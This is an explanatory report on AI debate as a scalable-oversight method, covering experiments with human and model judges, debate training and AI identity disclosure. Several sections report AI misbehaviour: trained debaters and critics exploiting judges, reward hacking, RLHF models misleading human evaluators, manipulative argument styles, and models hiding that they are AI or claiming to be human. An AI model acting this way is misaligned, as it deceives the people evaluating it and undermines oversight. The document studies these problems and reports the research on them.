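Suppose Ana claims that a number with many hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Ben can run a quick test that proves the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Ana then divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains it.

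Ben knows that one of these ten claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and nobody has published an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. If he guesses a range, Ana splits it into ten smaller ranges. After three rounds, he has a one in a thousand chance of still being on the right track, so Ana wins even though both debaters know she is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments came up unplanned in earlier experiments. One earlier solution made debaters write out their whole argument in a form that a person could check. A model that had written a large program would then have to explain how every part of it worked, so the judge would lose the benefit of focusing on one disputed point.

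Their newer solution, prover-estimator debate, no longer requires Ben to find the flaw:

1. Ana, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Ben, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how likely each combination of them is.
3. Ana picks a subclaim to examine next and says whether Ben's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach something simple enough for a person to check.

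Ana scores points for correctly identifying the direction of Ben's errors, and more points for larger errors. In the example of the ten ranges, Ben can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 10 percent chance of being the false one. He is then certain that Ana's overall claim is false, although he considers each subclaim 90 percent likely. Ana can't find the false subclaim either, so she will probably pick a true one, and Ben's estimate for it will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 percentage point, so obfuscation earns her very little.

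Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Ben can keep a dishonest Ana's average score low without needing much more computing power than she has, as long as she uses only a few subclaims at each step. They also prove that an honest Ana can win, but only if she can answer every subclaim herself and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

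Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Ana claims that most of the studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn her claim. If each favourable study has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that her claim is wrong is at most 20 percent. But if a conclusion depends on twenty subclaims all being true, and each has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion is wrong can be as high as 100 percent.

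If every argument for a true claim is that unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't separate true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable. Many policy arguments combine a lot of uncertain evidence, as the drug example does, so they may suit the protocol better than a long chain of deductions would.

For training, the result also depends on the models learning the best strategies and on people answering the simple final question correctly. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed the error.

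### Experiments with a hidden text

The first tests with natural language were discouraging. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two studies from 2022 in which human debaters argued for one or two turns and did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

Michael and colleagues had more success with longer debates and experienced debaters, mostly from New York University's debating team. The judges could not read the science-fiction stories, and before most of the debates they put the chance of each answer between 45 and 55 percent. Without any advice, they would therefore have been right about half the time. Their accuracy after hearing the arguments was as follows:

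| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

With human debaters, the ten-point advantage for debate was statistically significant, though only just. With GPT-4, there was no detectable difference. One explanation is that an opponent is more useful against someone who can lie well, and GPT-4 was a bad liar. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13 percent of the time.

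Michael and colleagues also examined the human debates that ended with the wrong verdict. In 46 percent of them, the honest debater had failed to make good use of evidence in the story. Better debaters should make this mistake less often, but they would probably also be better at defending the wrong answer.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues at Anthropic used language models as both debaters and judges, again with hidden stories. According to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, the judges were right 76 percent of the time after debates between models optimised to be persuasive, and 54 percent of the time in tests without a debate. It is unclear from the article whether the judges in those tests had a single adviser or no advice.

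These results depend partly on the judge being unable to see the story, since a debate then supplies quotations chosen by both sides. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate helps less when the judge can read the passage. So some of the benefit comes from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge reason about it.

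In 2024, a Google DeepMind team co-led by Zachary Kenton tested debate with and without an information gap, on tasks including mathematics, coding and logic. In Zhang and colleagues' summary, debate again did better than a consultant who is wrong half the time. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that, without an information gap, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly. Quanta Magazine wrote that debate "always led to more accuracy", which fits the comparison with consultancy but not the one with a judge working alone.

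Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. If an adviser chose its own answers and was right 90 percent of the time, a judge could reach 90 percent accuracy just by always agreeing with it.

### When the critic must know more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues therefore removed both the information gap and the forced lying. A model called the proposer answered a coding problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. A weaker model saw the problem and the answer and judged whether the answer was correct. In debates, but not in consultancies, a critic also examined the answer and said whether it agreed.

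They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself when a critic was present.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself |
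|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with simpler instructions) | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (could be chance) | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 53% |

The debater could solve more of the problems than the judge in all five pairs, but debate helped in only three, so being more capable in general was not enough. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the other two, it was no better, so it had nothing useful to tell the judge. Those two judges also tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of checking it.

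Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The critic's lack of expertise and the judge's lack of checking also appeared in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered more.

Where debate helped, judges approved incorrect answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Almost all of this improvement came from the critic's opening statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judges in these three pairs gave the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time. If this holds more widely, someone checking an AI's answer could ask for one independent critique and skip the rest of the debate.

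A contest may not be the best format for a weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step. This method beat debate by 6.3 percent on average with the weakest judge, but did slightly worse with the two stronger judges.

### What debaters learn from training

All these experiments used debates to help a judge reach a verdict. Training the debaters on the verdicts, as the 2018 proposal intended, demands more of the judge, because the debaters learn to argue in whatever way wins.

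In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated this pressure without training. They had a model write up to 20 answers to a coding question and kept the one that did best with the judge. This made the model win more often but its answers less accurate. Adding a critic removed the effect, though the test used only ten questions.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* had earlier found that judges were more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win. But those debaters had to defend answers the experimenters assigned.

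In *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) let the proposer choose its own answer. They trained a model as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics problems, with a much weaker model as the judge. This training improved the accuracy of the proposer's answers more than consultancy did, but less than training with the correct answers did.

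Meanwhile, the judge's verdicts got worse. It increasingly rejected correct answers, because the training rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected an answer and gave it no separate incentive to be honest. Wells and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they ran each version of the training only once.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test at Google DeepMind, with harder mathematics problems and more capable models. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training in which a model, rather than people, rates the answers. Reward hacking means getting high ratings without doing the task well.

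When the model trained without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising, but the accuracy of the model's answers eventually fell because it had learned to convince the judge of wrong answers. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

The highest accuracy was 72.6 percent without a critic and 74.7 percent with one, compared with 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore added 2.1 points, closing about 45 percent of the 4.7-point gap. That improvement is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy with a critic did not fall after its peak. On questions without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

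A proposer told to give wrong answers learned during training to ignore this instruction and became about as accurate as usual, apparently because being right was the easier way to win. This is some of the best evidence that truth has an advantage in these games.

The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to argue against them because its reward was higher when the judge rejected them. In early tests with no length limit on its criticism, it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge. To prevent this, Kenton and colleagues had to limit its criticism to 150 words or fewer, which also left it less room to explain subtle errors. They think debate training probably leads to judge exploitation unless the rules restrict the debaters.

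In a separate test, researchers trained only the critic, using the correct answers. It became fairly good at recognising which solutions were right, but when it was rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. A debater may be able to identify the right answer and still struggle to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge is inconsistent or slow to change its verdict.

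In the two training studies, the proposer's answers became more accurate, but the critics learned to attack correct answers as well as incorrect ones. The results are therefore more reassuring for someone who will use the proposer's answers than for someone who will listen to the debate.

### Motions with no answer key

The preschool motion has no answer key, unlike the mathematics problems and the questions about stories. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Quanta Magazine that results from tests with clearly right and wrong answers may not carry over to questions that need more nuance. Irving and colleagues wrote that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs in pictures and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

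The preschool motion is partly about facts, such as whether children who attended preschool went on to commit fewer crimes than similar children who didn't, and how much a subsidy would cost. These questions may be hard to settle, but they have right answers, and a debate can bring the judge closer to them or further away.

Other parts depend on values, such as how much a safer neighbourhood matters compared with shorter hospital waiting lists. For these parts, the closest thing to a true answer is the verdict the judge would reach, by their own values, after hearing every relevant fact and argument. The feature debates used a similar standard, and so does the holiday question, because the right destination depends on who is travelling. Two judges with different values could reach opposite verdicts on preschool and both be right by this standard.

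Even when a motion has no official answer, researchers could roughly test whether a short debate misleads people. They could compare the verdicts of people who heard the debate with those of similar people who spent several days studying the evidence. If the debate moved people away from the well-informed group's verdicts, it would be misleading them.

It would take less work to have the debaters swap sides and check whether the same side wins again, but the result would be harder to interpret. If the same side wins both times, as often happened with TreeDebater, listeners may have recognised the better case or just followed their existing beliefs.

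Such beliefs played little part in Michael and colleagues' experiment, because nobody has strong views about the plot of an unfamiliar story. Carro and colleagues have since tested people who started with mistaken beliefs, both alone and in groups, but they used factual claims about science and technology.

A debate can also change a judge's values. Michael and colleagues warn that debaters might persuade a judge to see a question in a way that goes against the judge's own interests. If a debater persuades a judge to care less about hospitals, the verdict may match the judge's new values perfectly, but the comparison with a well-informed group would need to use the old ones. Researchers would therefore have to ask judges what they care about before the debate starts.

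For the preschool motion, the evidence supports the third premise only for the factual claims, and only if the opponent can find the errors and the debate leaves enough time to explain them. No answer key could have shown whether Natarajan was right that the money would do more good elsewhere.

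## How well human judges can check machine argument

When one debater points out the other's mistake, the judge still has to recognise that it is a mistake. The fourth premise of the argument for trust is that human judges can do this well enough to benefit from whatever advantage the true side has.

A debate from Carro and colleagues' experiment shows what checking a machine's argument involves. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over what the United States did about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The first defended the true statement, that the government banned them and so held back an existing market. It cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The second defended the false statement, that the government paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. It argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

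To check the second argument, a judge has to notice that it fails if Concorde ever carried paying passengers. The judge then has to know what evidence would settle this, such as an airline timetable from the period. Finally, the judge has to weigh that evidence fairly against their existing beliefs, which is hard for someone who has always thought that nobody ever built a supersonic airliner.

Judges can also side with whichever debater sounds more reliable, without checking the arguments. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about model judges, recommends finding out whether a judge uses criticism as an opportunity to verify claims or as testimony. The distinction matters for human judges too, because a judge who relies on testimony is still taking a debater's word.

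### Judges who begin with the wrong belief

Carro and colleagues mainly studied prior beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes, and wrote a true and a false general statement about each. They also wrote ten narrower pairs of statements for each development, like the two about supersonic flights. Each person chose the general statement they believed, then chose from one of the narrower pairs and rated their confidence. After reading a three-round debate about that pair, they chose again. The researchers told them not to look anything up.

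About half the judges started with the wrong general belief. People were split fairly evenly on most topics, and the researchers balanced the rest by removing some responses at random. The experiment had 507 participants, but the main debate result comes from only 92 of them.

| What people did between their two answers | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
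| Read a debate (and later discussed it with other people) | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate (and later discussed it with two models) | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |

In the main condition, the number of correct judges rose from 38 to 53 out of 92. If all 92 had guessed between the two options, about 46 would be expected to be right, and 53 or more would be right about one time in eleven. The final score alone is therefore weak evidence that these judges could tell the true statement from the false one.

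The starting score of 41 percent was below chance because the researchers wrote each false statement to fit the false general belief. People who held that belief chose the right narrow statement 20 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for people who did not. Starting so low makes improvement easier, because even a debate that merely confused everyone into guessing would have raised the score to about 50 percent.

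But the judges did not seem to be guessing. Only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer switched away from it, whereas guessing would have led about half of them to switch. Of the 54 who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one. This is the most encouraging result in the experiment, although the other 35 still had the wrong answer after reading the debate.

People who questioned a single adviser changed their answers much more often. Of the 41 who started right, 18 switched to the wrong answer, and of the 39 who started wrong, 16 switched to the right one. The group's average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a bigger increase than among people who read debates.

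The people in the next two rows of the table also read a debate and answered again before any discussion began, so their results are a useful check on the main condition. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent. That final score is too far above 50 percent to be plausibly due to chance. The gain of about 10 points is probably a better estimate than the 16 points in the main condition, where the starting score was unusually low.

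In the main condition, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 percent among judges who started with the wrong general belief, and from 62 to 70 percent among the others. The debate helped the first group a lot, but they still did worse than chance.

The last row tests whether people can apply what they learn from a debate. For example, someone who read the debate about the 1970s ban might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit transfers to such questions, and point out that the final score was almost the same as that of people who answered about the debated statement itself. But the score was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests), and with groups this small, the true difference between the groups could be 13 to 15 points in either direction. The experiment therefore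 doesn't establish whether the benefit transfers.

### Contested claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject people have strong feelings about, asking judges whether specific claims about COVID-19 were true. They screened 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics as judges. Each judge took part in several sessions, for a total of 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and judges could question them.

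Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Rahman and colleagues say debate helped people with mainstream views most, by 15.2 points, compared with 4.7 for sceptics. But these figures are the differences between final scores after debate and after consultancy. Debate itself improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The gap was wider for mainstream judges mostly because consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63 to 56 percent. The 4.7-point gap among sceptics could be due to chance.

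A single consultant arguing for the wrong answer often persuaded judges who had started with the right one. In 140 such sessions about the pandemic, only 49 percent of judges still gave the right answer at the end. Among mainstream judges, the figure was 40 percent.

The study tests prior beliefs less directly than it appears to. Before hearing any arguments, the sceptics judged 62 percent of the claims correctly and the mainstream judges 64 percent, so a person's general outlook had little to do with their accuracy. For example, someone who strongly believes in masks could easily misjudge one of the claims, that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones.

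Judges' confidence in their first answer mattered more. When judges started with the wrong answer, a debate corrected them 62 percent of the time if they had little confidence in it, 50 percent if they were moderately confident, and 33 percent if they were highly confident.

These two experiments support a weak form of the fourth premise. Human judges gained about 7 to 10 points from reading or taking part in a debate, but 30 to 40 percent of their final answers were still wrong.

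### Finding what would settle the question

In both experiments, people had to rely on what the debaters told them. A real judge could look things up, which ought to help, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that doing research can also make people more confident in a wrong answer.

In one study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that its answers were usually, but not always, correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

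The freelancers were right 73 percent of the time with the list and 74 percent without it. GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time, so they would have done just as well by accepting all its answers. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right.

The participants' written explanations suggest why. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. But finding no contradiction means very little unless the reader knows, as a surgeon might, where one would turn up. GPT-4's lists of suggested questions were not much help. When its answer was wrong, experts thought only 39 percent of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

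An opponent who knew the subject could show the judge where to look. Recchia and colleagues tried a simple version of this in an earlier experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5. People who chatted with the model were right 69 percent of the time, and those who also saw one argument for each answer were right 73 percent of the time. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 is an old model and the arguments included no replies, so a full debate between current models might do better.

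### When style moves the verdict

Judges may also respond to features of an argument that have nothing to do with whether it is right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories. Two models each accused a different suspect, one of whom was guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers had one side use a manipulative style:

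- **Anchoring:** making an early piece of information dominate the case.
- **Fallacies:** using bad reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- **Jargon:** using technical language that adds no substance.
- **Verbosity:** arguing at greater length.

Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit, with a small bonus for a correct answer. The four manipulative styles shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right. Estimates for the individual styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant.

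Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so jargon is probably less persuasive on average than it was in their sample. But they told the models which tricks to use, and a model that had practised against thousands of judges might find more effective ones.

The results on speaking order are more worrying. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. The first speaker therefore won 63 percent of the verdicts when right and 59 percent when wrong, so being right made hardly any difference. But there were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order throughout, so some of the first speakers may just have had easier cases to argue.

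Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. Asking judges to concentrate on such evidence might help, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. People who are good at solving mysteries may look for physical evidence anyway.

### Training on human approval

Training a model on judges' verdicts rewards it for exploiting their weaknesses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) compared how accurately people evaluated a model's answers before and after ordinary training on human feedback, which was not intended to make the model deceptive. After the training, the model was better at appearing correct, and people confidently marked wrong answers as correct.

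That work used a model without an opponent. Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments showed that a critic can slow this process, at least when the judge is another model. Without a critic, Kenton and colleagues' model learned tricks such as impersonating other participants and adding comments like "The judge is convinced".

They also repeated the training with a weaker judge that could not solve the problems alone. Letting the first debater reply to the critic helped this judge more than it had helped the stronger one. With the reply, training under the weak judge produced answers nearly as accurate as training under the stronger judge with a critic but no reply. This is promising for human supervision, where the judge will often be the weaker party. But a weak model and a tired person are weak in different ways, so a similar experiment with people is needed to find out whether the reply helps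 them.

### Too many claims and too little arguing back

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) includes limited attention and throughput among the five main bottlenecks in human supervision. In the experiments with champion debaters, the full-speed AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. If checking each claim took 20 minutes, the time Recchia and colleagues allowed for each question, checking the whole conversation would take more than 12 hours.

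Debate reduces the judge's work because the opponent can pick out the claims that deserve attention. Debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment ran to at most 600 words, and sessions in Rahman and colleagues' lasted about 11 minutes. The gains of 7 to 10 points therefore come from short debates, each on a single narrow statement, and might not hold in an hour-long debate about preschool subsidies.

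People may also challenge a machine less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others to a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever the participant thought.

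People who believed they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their views more. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in arguing with something they can't persuade. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many said it had no real opinions or its position was fixed in advance.

It's not clear how far this extends to factual disputes, where people may argue to find out who is right as well as to persuade each other. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes research in which conversations with an AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised it as an AI.

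If Tomaino is right, the effect should matter most in a consultancy, where only the judge can raise objections. In a debate, the opposing machine raises them even when the judge doesn't make the effort. But the judge still has to ask about anything both debaters leave out.

### Juries and shared errors

One person's mistakes might matter less if several people judged the same debate. Suppose three jurors are each right 60 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least two of them are right is

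0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

so the majority does better than any one juror. With more jurors, it does better still. But if each juror is right only 40 percent of the time, the same formula gives 35 percent, and the vote makes things worse.

The calculation also fails when jurors make the same mistakes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes systematic error from random noise in human answers, which can average out over enough repeated questions. If everyone on a jury believes that Concorde never flew, adding more people who believe it will not help. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists possible sources of systematic error, including prior beliefs, limited attention and moral blind spots.

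Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that such errors could let dishonest debaters win. Carro and colleagues summarise their proposed remedy as a diverse jury. A debater can learn to exploit one judge's blind spot, but the same trick may not work on jurors with different blind spots. A jury whose members share a bias would therefore offer little protection.

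Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three, 72 in all, and counted each group's votes. By simple majority, the groups were right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent afterwards. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent.

These are the highest final scores for people in the study, but the gains of 19 points exaggerate what the juries added. Voting lowers a group's score when its members are usually wrong and raises it when they are usually right, so the group's gain is larger than its members' gain. Three independent judges who were each right 58.6 percent of the time, as people were after reading a debate, would reach the right majority about 63 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the juries did. Weighting votes by confidence produced only two more correct groups out of 72.

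The researchers also formed these groups after the experiment, so the "jurors" never met. When other participants discussed a debate in online chats of three to ten minutes, their accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0 to 62.2 percent.

Splitting the 72 groups by what most members believed at the start gives the most direct evidence on shared errors. Groups that started with a correct majority were right 83 percent of the time under simple voting. Those that started with a mistaken majority improved from 19 to 42 percent, which is still worse than a coin toss. A jury does not remove a false belief that most of its members hold, so choosing the jurors matters more than how their votes are counted.

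### Models in the jury box

Models read much faster than people, which makes them tempting substitutes for human judges. Carro and colleagues tried several as judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though this could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, a drop that chance almost certainly doesn't explain.

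The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from debate. The researchers also had models imitate mistaken people by instructing them to hold the false general belief. Under this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13 to 8 percent after the debates. But the researchers had told it both to stay true to its assigned view and to change its mind if the reasons were good enough, so when it stuck to the false belief, it may simply have been following the first instruction.

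As the theory predicts, discussion tended to spread mistakes in three-member panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies. Members who were outnumbered after the debate gave in to the majority 26 percent of the time when they had the right answer and 18 percent when they had the wrong one. This pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, and discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-member panels from 58 to 64 percent. The researchers also gave members of the mixed panels different personas, so either change could be responsible.

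Even different models may be less independent than they look. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine model judges carried about as much information as two independent ones, and that the best single judge outperformed the whole panel. The tests were on how sentences relate to each other in meaning, not on debates, but a standard statistical formula shows how this can happen. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then n judges are worth about

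n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.4, nine judges are worth 9 ÷ 4.2, or about 2.1. A thousand would be worth only 2.5, so adding more judges of the same kind would be a waste of money. A debater that found an argument to fool one of them would probably fool most of the others too.

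## Disclosing that a machine is speaking, for whom and to what end

The fifth premise of the argument for trust is that judges can see enough of who is speaking, on what evidence and for what reasons to check the arguments. Nature's editors wanted people to know that they were facing a machine, which seems an easy demand to meet. But a listener might want to know at least four things about an AI debater:

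- **Identity:** the speaker is a machine.
- **Side:** someone assigned it the position it is defending.
- **Aim:** it is trying to change the listener's mind.
- **Sponsor:** a particular person or organisation deployed it and answers for what it does.

Having an assigned side is easy to confuse with trying to persuade. A law student who writes the best case for one party in a practice trial has an assigned side, but she isn't trying to convince her tutor that the party was right. A health service's chatbot that urges smokers to quit is meant to persuade them, but it would never be assigned to argue for smoking.

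If listeners know that the speaker was assigned its side, they know that its support is no evidence that the side is right. If they know its aim, they have reason to ask what it left out. Knowing the sponsor suggests where to look for those omissions and whom to complain to.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a chatbot on a parenting website argues that the government should subsidise preschool. A banner labels it as an AI, but the page doesn't disclose that a chain of nurseries pays for it. A parent who reads the banner has no particular reason to wonder why the chatbot never brings up payments to parents who look after their children at home. People in Velez and colleagues' field experiment were in a similar position, since they knew they were using a chatbot but not that it was trying to persuade them.

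Suppose a spokesman at a public meeting reads out a speech that a language model wrote. It would be false to say that a machine is speaking. The audience can see who is responsible for the words, but not whether he checked them. Someone who writes a speech has usually read something about each claim in it, whereas this spokesman may be seeing some claims for the first time as he says them. Knowing whether he checked the claims would help the audience more than knowing which program he used.

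The last case is a debater that openly states its assigned side. Project Debater came close to this in San Francisco, where the audience knew that it was a machine built by IBM, that it had to argue for subsidies, and that it was competing for their votes. They could discount its advocacy, but they still couldn't tell whether its figures were right.

When two copies of the same model debate each other, the format makes the sides and the aim clear, so disclosing them matters most when one system argues alone.

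### Asking the machine

People are not good at recognising machines without help. By July 2026, Lancaster University's *Original editions*, a set of public tests, had collected 139,152 judgements on whether writing, speech and singing came from a person or an AI. Average accuracy on the three tests ranged from 54.6 to 69.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to act like a human, participants picked it as the person 73 percent of the time.

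*Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, March 2026) proposes that a model should always say it is an AI when someone asks directly. Most of the team work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They argue that a company building a product on a model can leave out an AI label, and that hidden watermarks only help people who have the tools to detect them. If developers build disclosure into the model, it should work in any product that uses the model. Developers could do this through training, or with a filter that spots questions about identity and corrects the reply.

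The rule covers only direct questions, so that people can still enjoy role-play. A model playing someone's partner may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" but must answer "Are you a human?" truthfully. Gausen and colleagues treat the first question as one about the model's role. A debater's assigned side also seems more like a role than an identity, so a model could follow this rule and still let a listener believe it had chosen its side on the merits.

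In *RealityTest*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (June 2026) studied how people ask whether they are talking to an AI. They first surveyed 503 people in the UK, 63 percent of whom had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, mostly in customer service. They then described such situations to 784 people from 49 countries and asked what each would say next to find out. Participants typed or spoke 3,152 replies in total, each in one of five languages.

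Only 31 percent of the replies asked directly whether the speaker was a machine. Another 18 percent asked about the speaker's life, as in "Are you married?", and 11 percent asked for something a machine might not manage, such as a video call. About 3 percent tried tricks that are known to confuse AI systems. The other 37 percent did not probe the speaker's identity. Some of these respondents wanted to check in another way or end the conversation, and some had misunderstood the task. Direct questions were less common in dating scenarios, probably because asking might offend a real person.

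This is a problem for disclosure by design, because the rule would have required a model to identify itself in reply to fewer than a third of these messages. People could follow up with a direct question, but they would have to know that it gets a reliable answer.

Current models don't reliably disclose that they are AI when asked. Researchers put the question directly to 17 text models and 6 speech models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instructions about disclosure. The text models clearly identified themselves as AI between 8 and 92 percent of the time, and the speech models between 10 and 57 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 disclosed 86 percent of the time and its older GPT-4o only 13 percent, while Google's models were among the lowest. These rates don't show how often the models lied, because the researchers counted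 evasive answers as failures along with claims to be human.

The wording of the question affected disclosure more than the choice of model did. Wording explained 26 percent of the variation in disclosure among text models and 37 percent among speech models, while the choice of model explained 18 and 10 percent. For some questions, even Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI less than half the time.

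The researchers then took the three best models of each kind and varied their instructions. These models disclosed that they were machines 75 to 91 percent of the time without a role to play, and 52 to 78 percent with one. Adding one sentence that asked for concealment cut the rates to between 3 and 27 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90 percent without a role to under 5 percent with the added sentence. Asking a model whether it is a machine therefore works worst when the operator wants to hide that fact, which is also when a label is least likely to be present.

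In *Is This a Bot?*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Wynne tested eight leading models on longer tasks. All eight concealed their identity when the operator told them to, and seven claimed to be human even without being told to when the task rewarded it. If audiences vote more readily for people, developers who train a debater to win votes might accidentally reward it for claiming to be human. Newer models may behave better than the ones in these tests, but the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 suggests that developers' training choices make a large difference.

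### What the law requires

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. That date had been in some doubt because in July the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed other parts of the Act. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, confirms that the transparency duties are in force. *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026), a summary from the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that the Omnibus deferred certain obligations under Article 50, but not most of them.

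Article 50(1) covers AI systems that interact directly with people. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must design it so that people are informed that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this exception to cases where an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt.

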